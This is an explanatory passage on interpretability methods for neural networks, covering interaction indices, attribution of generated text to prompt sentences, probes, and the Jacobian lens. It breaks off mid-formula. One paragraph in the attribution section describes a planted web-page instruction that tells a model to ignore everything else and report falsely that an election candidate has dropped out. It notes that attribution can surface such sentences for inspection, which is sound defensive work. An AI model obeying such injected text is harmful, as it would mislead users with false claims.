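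An interaction between red and square still doesn't show binding, because the product $rs$ is also 1 for a red circle next to a blue square. Detecting a red square requires features with positions, such as $r_1$ and $s_1$ for the object on the left and $r_2$ and $s_2$ for the one on the right. The function $r_1s_1 + r_2s_2$ binds red to square, whereas a function that outputs 1 for any red and any square does not. For a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, both functions output 1, and in both, $r_1$ and $s_1$ receive equal credit and have an interaction of 1. Exchanging the two shapes distinguishes the functions, because the first then outputs 0 and the second still outputs 1.

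### Scores for groups of features

An *interaction index* gives scores to groups of features as well as to single ones. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) write the joint effect of a group $S$, when the features in another set $T$ are already present, as

$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L).$$

For a pair, this is the same calculation as for the red square. An interaction index averages the result over every possible set $T$. The Banzhaf interaction index weights every set equally, and the Shapley interaction index weights them by size.

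In the earlier example, the snout and the left ear have a joint effect of 1 if the right ear is missing and 0 if it is present, so both indices give them ½. The two ears have a joint effect of 0 without the snout and −1 with it, which averages to −½. A negative score means the features are partly redundant. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) found both signs when a vision-language model described a photograph as a dog playing with a basketball. The dog and the ball interacted positively, while different parts of the dog interacted negatively.

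The difficulty is the number of groups. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Kang and colleagues could run the existing interaction methods only on short inputs.

### Searching for the few interactions that matter

SPEX gets around this by assuming that only a few interactions matter much. It writes the output for a masked input as

$$f(m) = \sum_k (-1)^{\langle m, k\rangle} F(k),$$

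where $m$ records which features are visible, $k$ picks out a group, and $\langle m, k\rangle$ is the number of visible features in that group. $F(k)$ is the group's *Fourier coefficient*. For the product $rs$, the coefficients are −¼ for red, −¼ for square and ¼ for the pair. For the average, they are −¼, −¼ and 0, so only the pair's coefficient separates the two functions.

SPEX chooses its masks so that the results can be sorted into 256 bins, each holding the sum of many coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many bins will contain only one large coefficient. To identify the group of features that coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs with certain features switched between visible and hidden. A switch reverses the coefficient's sign if it affects an odd number of features in the group, so the pattern of signs identifies the group. An error-correcting code, of the kind used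 in digital communications, allows the group to be identified despite noise. SPEX then subtracts the coefficients it has found, which can leave other bins with a single large coefficient, and repeats the search.

It does this with three sets of 256 masks. For inputs of 974 to 1,992 features, each set needs 56 patterns of switches, for a total of 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs. Inputs of 12 to 36 features need half as many runs (21,504), although they have far fewer possible groups.

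Kang and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a model's output each explanation could predict on 10,000 new random masks. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average output.

| Input | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Film reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
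| Questions on several articles, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SHAP scores very poorly at predicting outputs for random masks, but Shapley values are meant for a different task, which is to add up to the output for the full input. The test also favours explanations that fit the model's behaviour on heavily damaged text. With 1,000 words, nearly every random mask hides between 450 and 550 of them, so the scores are a poor guide to how well an explanation handles small changes to the original.

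A better test of an explanation is to change the input features it identifies and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading *away* from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two uses of the word "trolley", while SPEX found a strong interaction among those two words, "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with synonyms such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This supports the idea that the model was reacting to the familiar puzzle as a whole. However, this is only one prompt, and replacing just "pulling" and "lever"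 would be a useful further check.

### Cheaper searches with decision trees

Tens of thousands of runs is too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number about tenfold by exploiting a pattern in the interactions. When a group of features mattered, the groups made by leaving out one feature also mattered in more than 80% of cases on average. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX trains a collection of trees to predict the model's output on masked inputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees. With 100 features, the experiments used between about 1,300 and 5,300 runs. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy on film reviews and image captions. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that most interactions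 in language models are close to zero.

The trees do less well when a group of inputs matters but its members don't matter separately. Dejl and colleagues' network is the simplest case. Its average output is ½ over the two masks that leave the first input visible, and also ½ over the two that hide it. The same is true of the second input, so a tree gains nothing by splitting on either one.

Interactions computed from the trees also describe the trees rather than the original model. Thies and colleagues' method, ProxySHAP, can correct for this by estimating the interactions in the trees' errors and adding them back. The correction is noisy, and for groups of up to $k$ features among $n$, they recommend it mainly when $n$ is below 30 or the number of runs is far above $n^{k-1}$. For triples among 1,000 features, that means far more than a million runs. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP generally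 had lower errors than earlier methods, including ProxySPEX. Many of the models being explained were made of trees, which could favour ProxySHAP, but it still outperformed the earlier methods on other kinds of model.

Thies and colleagues also applied ProxySHAP to CLIP, using 200 image-caption pairs with 60 to 72 features each, counting both image patches and words. ProxySHAP explained CLIP's scores better than ProxySPEX and an earlier regression method did, and the correction took about ten times as long without improving the result. Thies and colleagues scored groups of at most two features. Such scores can link an image patch to "red" and the same patch to "square", but whether CLIP matches that patch to "red square" as a unit depends on the patch and both words together, so measuring this would require scoring groups of three.

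## Attributing generated text to the prompt

A classifier produces one score to explain. A language model that writes a paragraph makes a separate prediction for every token, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. The probability of a whole response is the product of these predictions:

$$P(R \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i} P(r_i \mid \text{prompt}, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

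This gives one number to attribute. To explain a single sentence of the response, we multiply only the factors for that sentence's tokens.

The formula keeps the earlier part of the response fixed, so it measures only the prompt's direct effect on the text that follows. Suppose a travel article mentions that Rome is hot in July, and the model writes "Rome is hot in July. Pack light clothes." If we delete the sentence about heat from the article but keep the model's first sentence, the advice to pack light clothes stays likely. If the model instead writes the whole response again from the edited article, the advice may disappear. This second test measures the article's total effect on the advice, including its influence through the model's own earlier words.

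Attribution also requires choosing whether to assign credit to tokens, sentences or documents. Sentences are a common compromise, because a long prompt has far fewer sentences than tokens and a person can check a sentence more easily than a single word.

### Deleting sentences at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted LIME's approach to generated text. Their method keeps the question and the response fixed, deletes each sentence of the supplied context with probability ½, and computes the probability $f$ of the original response. After a few dozen rounds with different random deletions, it fits a linear model by minimizing

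$$\sum_{v}\Big(\ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} - b - \sum_i w_i v_i\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|,$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is still there and 0 if not. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score.

The logarithm converts the probability to log-odds, which suit a linear model better because they have no upper or lower limit. Suppose the log-odds of a response are −3 with no context, and that sentence A adds 2 and sentence B adds 5. Deleting A lowers the log-odds by 2 whether or not B is present, but it lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.88 if B is present and from 0.27 to 0.05 if B is absent.

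The last term penalizes every nonzero weight. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and the method used only 32 rounds of deletion. Ordinary least squares would have infinitely many perfect fits to so few measurements, but the penalty favours fits that give few sentences a nonzero weight. This works because few sentences usually matter. In the Antarctic example, two of them accounted for most of the effect, and deleting both had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects.

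Random deletion also handles repetition. If two sentences state the same fact and the model needs only one, deleting one sentence at a time gives both a score of zero, as with the either-or unit. Under random deletion, keeping either sentence raises the chance that the fact is available from ½ to 1, so both get credit. As with LIME, the scores don't show that either sentence could replace the other.

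On summarization and two kinds of question answering, 32 rounds were enough to match or beat scores based on attention, gradients, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also improved a model's answers by keeping only the highest-scoring sentences and asking the question again. However, every new response needs another 32 rounds.

### Attention as a cheaper signal

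Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's outputs. The weights seem usable as attributions because they determine how much information each attention component, or *head*, copies from each token, and the model already computes them.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes the main experiments that challenge using attention weights to measure importance. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that attention weights agreed poorly with gradients and other measures of importance, and that they could often change the weights a great deal without much effect on the output. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith set individual weights to zero and found that removing larger weights tended to have larger effects, but that gradients predicted the effects better.

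Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative attention weights one input at a time, without showing that a trained model would produce them. They trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original model with different attention. When they gave these weights to a simpler model, it did worse than with the original weights, which suggests that the original weights had captured something useful about the words. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the definition of explanation and on the test.

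A token with a high attention weight can contribute less to the answer than one with a low weight. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, but at a weight of 1 the first token's information would add nothing to the answer's logit and the second's would add 5. Their contributions are 0.9 × 0 = 0 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A weight can also point to the wrong word, since a head that attends to "live" in "where does Bob live?" may be collecting information about Bob.

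Attention heads in a language model differ widely, so attributions based on attention depend heavily on which heads are used. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head attended strongly to the three distances in the match report, while others attended to words with no clear connection to the answer. In the *ContextCite* tests, attention averaged over all heads did nearly as well as random deletion on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

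Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry therefore learn how far to trust each head. Their method, AT2, scores source $i$ as

$$a_i = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \alpha_{\ell h}(i),$$

where $\alpha_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response. They choose the coefficients $\theta$ to predict the effects of random ablations on 2,000 training examples, with 32 ablations each. That takes 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run, so the method saves computation after roughly 2,000 responses.

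AT2 performed about as well as using many ablations to fit a new linear model for each response, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average performed poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself.

Both sides are therefore partly right. Raw attention is not a dependable explanation, but attention weighted by head can predict the effect of removing a source. The evidence for this comes from ablations, though. AT2's coefficients are also the same for every prompt, so if a usually reliable head retrieves information that later layers don't use, AT2 will still credit the source.

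### Credit through reasoning steps

Direct effects are a poor guide when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Suppose a prompt has three sentences: Tim has 3 boxes, each box holds 4 pens, and he gives away 2 pens. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12 pens" and then "12 − 2 = 10 pens". The last step uses only the 12 from the previous step and the 2 from the prompt. A method that reports only the prompt's direct effects on the answer would attribute it entirely to the third sentence, even though the 12 was computed from the first two.

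Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to score the sentences of a model's reasoning. Here, those scores would show that "3 × 4 = 12 pens" is important, but not where that step came from.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) chains these scores together in a graph. An existing attribution method first scores how much each earlier piece of text, in the prompt or the response, affects each generated sentence. Walker and Ewetz then replace negative scores with zero and divide each sentence's remaining scores by their sum, so that its incoming links add up to 1. Their graph connects only pieces of text, unlike attribution graphs that include a network's internal features.

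Suppose the first step has an attribution of 0.5 to each of the first two prompt sentences, and the answer has an attribution of 0.6 to the first step and 0.4 to the third prompt sentence.

| Prompt sentence | Direct credit for the answer | Credit through the first step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 boxes | 0 | 0.6 × ½ = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 pens in each | 0 | 0.6 × ½ = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Gives away 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

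Another way to read the totals is to imagine walking backwards from the answer, choosing each link with a probability equal to its strength and stopping at the prompt. A sentence's total is the chance of stopping there. If $A$ is the table of link strengths, one formula adds up routes of every length:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

The sum is finite because links run only from earlier text to later text.

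Walker and Ewetz compared chaining with adding up direct effects alone, using five attribution methods. They deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and recorded how quickly the output's probability fell. On a question-answering dataset and a task of repeating facts from the prompt, chaining improved the results by 11% on average and did better in all 40 comparisons. On arithmetic problems, the average gain was 16%. The gain depended heavily on the attribution method. For the fact task on Qwen 3 8B, one deletion score, where lower is better, fell from 0.207 to 0.159 with a method that removes one sentence at a time, but only from 0.210 to 0.202 with Integrated Gradients.

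They also added irrelevant sentences to the arithmetic problems and measured the share of necessary sentences that got roughly equal credit. Chaining raised this measure by 40% on average, but it often remained low in absolute terms. With sentence removal on Llama 3 8B, for example, it rose from 0.26 to 0.44, so more than half of the necessary sentences still got too much or too little credit.

Because the links into each step must add up to 1, a step that comes entirely from the model's weights still passes full credit back to the prompt. If the model writes "Rome is in Italy" from memory, this rule scales up small stray scores for the prompt until they account for the whole step. ContextCite could give every sentence a score near zero in that case. Replacing negative scores with zero also hides any sentence that counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz tried relaxing each rule and got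 considerably worse results, partly because positive and negative credit cancel unpredictably over long chains.

### What the 2026 methods need

Several newer methods avoid repeated ablation but require different levels of access to the model. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) works backwards through the network from the answer token. Shilpika and colleagues compare a response's probability with and without knowledge of each prompt token. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model on prompts and responses. *MultAttnAttrib* (University of Massachusetts Amherst and Adobe Research, 2026) uses selected attention heads to locate evidence in documents with text and images.

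| Method | Access to the model | Preparation | Work for each attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jantsch and colleagues | Weights and activations | A few settings to choose | One run forward and one backward |
| Shilpika and colleagues | Probability of every possible next token | None | Runs with replacement tokens |
| Rezaee and colleagues | Text only | 20,000 queries | No queries |
| *MultAttnAttrib* | Attention weights | 90 labelled examples | One run forward |

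Shilpika and colleagues' score for a prompt token is

$$A = \ln \frac{P(\text{response} \mid \text{full prompt})}{P(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt with that token unknown})}.$$

The denominator is the average of the response's probability over every token that could fill the gap, weighted by the model's probability for each token given the rest of the prompt. This average resembles the conditional value function used with Shapley values. Suppose the response "Rome" has a probability of 0.9 if the question is about Bob and 0.1 if it is about Alice. If the two names are equally likely, the denominator is 0.5 and "Bob" scores ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. If the rest of the prompt gives "Bob" a probability of 0.99, the score falls to about 0.01, although the answer depends on the name just as much.

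A negative score means that the response would have been more likely with other tokens. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a rambling answer to one prompt that began with "Passage", and part of that word had a negative score. Changing "Passage" to "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer. Shilpika and colleagues tested only seven prompts, on eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights. The method won't work through a commercial interface that hides the probabilities.

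Rezaee and colleagues' method needs only the text of prompts and responses. They train a small network to give a low score, or *energy*, to real pairs of prompts and responses and a high one to mismatched pairs. A second network then learns to pick the prompt sentences that keep the energy low for a chosen sentence of the response. Training takes 20,000 queries, but LIME can need 1,000 for each prompt and would reach that total after 20 prompts.

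To test the selections, Rezaee and colleagues had the model generate text again from the selected sentences alone, and then from all the others. They measured how strongly each new text implied the original sentence and subtracted the second score from the first. For biographies by Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 0.108 for the trained network, 0.131 for LIME, −0.244 for random selection, and 0.066 for prompting the model to identify the sentences that had mattered. For Gemma-2-9B, prompting the model gave 0.289, higher than LIME (0.250) and the trained network (0.228). The trained network also learns which sentences tend to go together, and Rezaee and colleagues describe its attributions as observational rather than causal.

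### When the evidence is spread out

Jantsch and colleagues start with the vector that the model uses to score the answer token and carry it backward through each layer. In attention layers, they divide the contribution between the information that a head copied and the matching that determined where it copied from. Each input token's attribution score is the dot product of its input vector and the vector carried back to its position.

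The scores were tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways. Blanking out the highest-scoring tokens should make the right answer less likely, and blanking out everything else should leave it likely. The results below subtract the first measure from the second, so higher is better.

| Method | Completing facts | Reading comprehension | Sentiment of film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
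| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass, an earlier decomposition method | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Plain averaged attention came close to the best result on reading comprehension, where the answer is usually in one short passage. Every method did far worse on sentiment, and DePass did worse than chance.

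A film review has many words that support the same verdict. *DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) gives a product review for which GPT-4.1 listed eight words as evidence of a negative verdict, including "hated", "trash" and "hassle". If any three of them are enough for the model, blanking out the top five won't change the verdict, even if the ranking is perfect. Jantsch and colleagues' own method shows this effect, since blanking out its top tokens left the answer's probability measure at 69 on film reviews, compared with 18 on reading comprehension. Part of the drop in the table therefore comes from redundancy in the reviews, which makes any short list of words a poor summary of why the model answered as it did.

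### Cited sources and influential sources

When a chatbot puts a citation after a sentence, readers tend to assume that the sentence came from that source. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues distinguish *corroborative* attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from *contributive* attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to write it. Suppose a model learned in training that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and is then given an article containing that fact. The article supports the model's answer, but deleting the article might not change the answer. If the model instead misinterprets a sentence in a source and writes something false, the source caused the false statement but doesn't support it.

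*MultAttnAttrib* is a corroborative method, even though it reads the model's internal attention. The researchers chose a passage or image, then had a model write a question and answer from it. The method receives the finished answer and has to find the original evidence. It selects heads whose attention to the evidence drops when material from another document replaces it, which tests what the heads attend to rather than what changes the answer.

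A simpler way to find support for generated text is to ask a model for citations. Using Qwen3-VL-30B, *MultAttnAttrib* did better than asking that model for citations and took about 2 seconds instead of 16. With a search tool, it scored 0.665 on text, where 1 means that every citation is right and none is missing. GPT-5.4, prompted for citations and given a similar search tool, scored 0.888. On images, *MultAttnAttrib* scored higher than GPT-5.4.

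A high score of this kind is weak evidence of influence. The same caution applies to the results of Joshi and colleagues, who judged their word rankings by agreement with GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 can rank a word as important even if the word didn't affect the model that made the prediction.

The difference matters when someone hides an instruction in a web page, such as an order to ignore everything else and report that a candidate has dropped out of an election. The planted sentence may have caused the false answer, but a search for support would treat it as evidence. ContextCite ranked such sentences as the most influential in the context more than 95% of the time, so a person could inspect them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also combined the two kinds of attribution by finding the sentences that had most influenced a statement, then asking the model whether those sentences supported it. Llama-3-8B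 was better at recognizing its own wrong answers this way than when it reread the whole context.

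## Probes: reading what a layer holds

A probe uses the activations in one layer to predict a property of the input or something that follows from it. Probes can help because scores for parts of the prompt don't show what the network computed from them. For example, if a language model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", a high score for "webs" doesn't show whether the model represented the animal as a spider.

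### Training a linear probe

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues trained probes on 113 yes-or-no questions for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). One question was whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and another was whether a named athlete played basketball. The procedure for each question was as follows:

1. Collect inputs and label each one 1 for yes or 0 for no.
2. Run the language model on every input and record one layer's activations at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole text.
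3. Train a small classifier to predict the labels from the activations, leaving the language model's own weights unchanged.
4. Test the classifier on inputs that it didn't see in training.

For a linear probe, the classifier is a weighted sum of the activations $h$, converted into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training chooses the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$. Testing the probe on held-out examples matters because it can easily fit its training examples by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues used at most 1,024 training examples per question, while an activation vector in their main model, Gemma-2-9B, has 3,584 numbers. With more weights than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones.

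A linear probe suits a distributed code because it measures a direction instead of a single unit. Suppose a layer has two units, French text adds (1, 1) to their activations, and text about food adds (1, −1). A probe with weights of 4 and 4 and a constant of −4 gives these results:

| Text | Activations | Weighted sum | Probability of French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither French nor about food | (0, 0) | −4 | 0.02 |
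| French | (1, 1) | 4 | 0.98 |
| About food | (1, −1) | −4 | 0.02 |
| French and about food | (2, 0) | 4 | 0.98 |

Neither unit is enough alone, because the first has the same value for French text as for text about food, and the second is 0 in both the top and bottom rows. However, a linear probe misses properties that the network stores as products of activations. Much of the binding between colours and shapes in vision models seems to be stored this way.

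### Whether the probe learned the task by itself

A probe might be accurate because it learned the task from its labels, with little help from the network. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a *control task*, for which they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random. "Dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. Because these labels follow no rule, a probe can only memorize them word by word.

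The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's *selectivity*:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task, and it was almost as good at memorizing nonsense as at the real task. Low selectivity leaves it unclear what the probe relied on, as Barez and colleagues explain, but it doesn't prove that a layer lacks the property.

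Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, and a probe can use that to memorize each word's usual part of speech.

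If that explanation is right, control accuracy depends on the layer as well as the probe, which is a weakness in the method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) confirmed this dependence by replacing the trained network with a random one, which substantially lowered accuracy on the control task. Selectivity is therefore best for comparing probes on the same layer.

### Information that the network doesn't need

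Even if the information comes from the network, the network may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to determine whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs with both main verbs in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer. They then probed the networks for tense, using sentences in both past and present.

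For a network that represents a sentence by adding up its word vectors, the probe was right 82.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on an equal number of ordinary pairs, it was right 82.4% of the time. The results were similar when the probe predicted whether the subject or the object was singular or plural.

Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. With random initial vectors and the full training set, accuracy on tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. This was still above chance, and accuracy was again almost the same whether or not tense could have been useful.

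Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task where a network judged whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the answer. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information, so probes may detect more of it in large networks, which have more room for it.

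### Removing the information

A more direct test is to remove the information and see whether the network's output gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property and deleted the part of each activation vector that lay along the probe's direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w,$$

where $\hat w$ is the direction scaled to length one. They then trained a new probe on what remained and deleted its direction too, continuing until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. (A probe for a property with many possible labels has several directions, and they deleted all of them at each step.) Finally, they passed the remaining activations to BERT's output layer, which had to predict the word at each position. BERT could see the word in this test, so its accuracy beforehand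 was 94%.

Deleting many directions does damage whatever they represent, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted equal numbers of random directions:

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | With random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
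| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The output layer clearly depends on parts of speech, or on something closely tied to them. It doesn't seem to need information about where phrases start, although a probe can detect it. We can conclude little from the result for grammatical relations, because BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions and deleting 738 of them would ruin almost any prediction.

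Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance, although they tested only six properties, too few to rule out a correlation. The results also depend on the task. When they hid the word from BERT, as in its training, deleting information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than deleting random directions did.

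*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why the common shortcut of deleting only the direction that one probe found can mislead. Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and a probe uses the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can still get $y$ from the second copy. If later layers use the first copy, the output gets much worse even though the layer still holds $y$. The output doesn't change if they use the second copy instead, even though the network needs $y$.

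Jiang found something similar in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. On this task, deleting one direction removed close to a third of a transformer's accuracy, but a new probe on the altered layer was as accurate as the old one. Jiang then repeated the deletion until no linear probe worked, as in amnesic probing. In two larger pretrained models, this removed 71% and 89% of the accuracy on the task, while deleting equal numbers of random directions removed less than 3%.

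In every pretrained model, probe accuracy peaked several layers after the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage. High probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where a network uses a property. Even repeated deletion removes only what linear probes can find, so a network might still use a nonlinear copy of the property.

### From a direction to its effect on the output

Instead of deleting a direction, researchers can calculate how moving along it would change the output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call their method TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. To find out whether stripes matter to the label "zebra", they collect photographs of striped things and random photographs, then train a linear probe to tell them apart from one layer's activations. The *concept activation vector* $v$ is the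 probe's direction, scaled to length one. For each photograph $x$ of a zebra, they compute

$$S(x) = \nabla_h\, y \cdot v,$$

where $\nabla_h\, y$ is the gradient of the "zebra" logit with respect to that layer's activations. With a gradient of (2, −1) and a vector of (0.6, 0.8), for example, $S$ is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S$ is positive.

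Even unrelated photographs produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore train the probe about 500 times with different random photographs, and accept a result only if the scores differ consistently from 0.5. For zebras, they used this check to reject a high score for "dotted" in one layer and kept "striped".

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on four networks trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, varying how often the captions were wrong. They measured how much each network relied on the captions by removing them from test photographs. The TCAV scores closely matched these results for cabs and cucumbers. They then showed 50 people heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and a similar method, and asked how important the picture and the caption were. The participants chose correctly only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about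 as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

A TCAV score describes a whole class of photographs instead of a single prediction. It relies on plain gradients, so saturation can hide the stripes' contribution entirely. It also counts only the sign of $S$, so a tiny positive effect in every photograph gives the maximum score of 1. The concept vector may also represent something other than the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because of the suits in the example photographs.

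### Probes compared with sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders also find directions in a layer, but without labels. If their features match the concepts a network uses, a probe built from a few of them should need less data and be more robust to misleading data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by choosing the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average values differed most between the two labels and training a linear probe on those alone.

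They then imagined a researcher who tries several methods on each question and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Adding autoencoder probes to the options would have led this researcher to choose one for 14 of the 113 questions, and the average test score would have fallen slightly.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested autoencoder probes under harder conditions, using as few as two training examples, making one of the labels rare, or flipping up to half of the labels at random. The autoencoder features didn't improve the average result in any of these conditions. The autoencoder probes also often did worse than ordinary ones when the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for instance when the text was in another language.

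*SynthSAEBench* (2026) rules out, in an artificial setting, the possibility that the labels or questions were too noisy to show an advantage. It generates activations from known features. On a measure where 1 means every detection is right and none is missing, ordinary linear probes averaged 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. Some gap is to be expected, because the probes had labels for each feature and the autoencoder had none.

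*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applied both linear probes and autoencoders to a network trained on data from a particle detector. A linear probe could predict when the estimate of a particle's direction would be far off, scoring 0.925 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. No single autoencoder feature passed the tests for this property. But an autoencoder can reveal properties that nobody thought to train a probe for.

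### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that needs neither labels nor a second trained network. It builds on the *logit lens*, which skips the remaining layers and feeds the residual stream at an intermediate layer straight into the model's output step, producing a list of words. The logit lens works fairly well in late layers but often produces gibberish in earlier ones, because later layers change how the residual stream represents information.

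The *Jacobian lens*, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for those changes. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, here of every number in the final layer's vector with respect to every number in the vector at layer $\ell$. The researchers averaged this table over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

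The average covers every token position $t$ in each prompt and every position $t'$ from there onwards, so it includes effects on later words. To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual output step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the final vector into one logit per token, and norm is the normalization applied before it.

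A toy example shows what $J_\ell$ adds. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, which the output step uses as the logits for "the" and "spider", in that order. If the later layers typically swap the two numbers, an activation of (2, 0) tends to produce a higher logit for "spider". The logit lens leaves out the swap and scores "the" higher, while the Jacobian lens uses $J_\ell$ to turn (2, 0) into (0, 2) and scores "spider" higher.

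Apart from the normalization, a token's score is the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector,

$$v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t,$$

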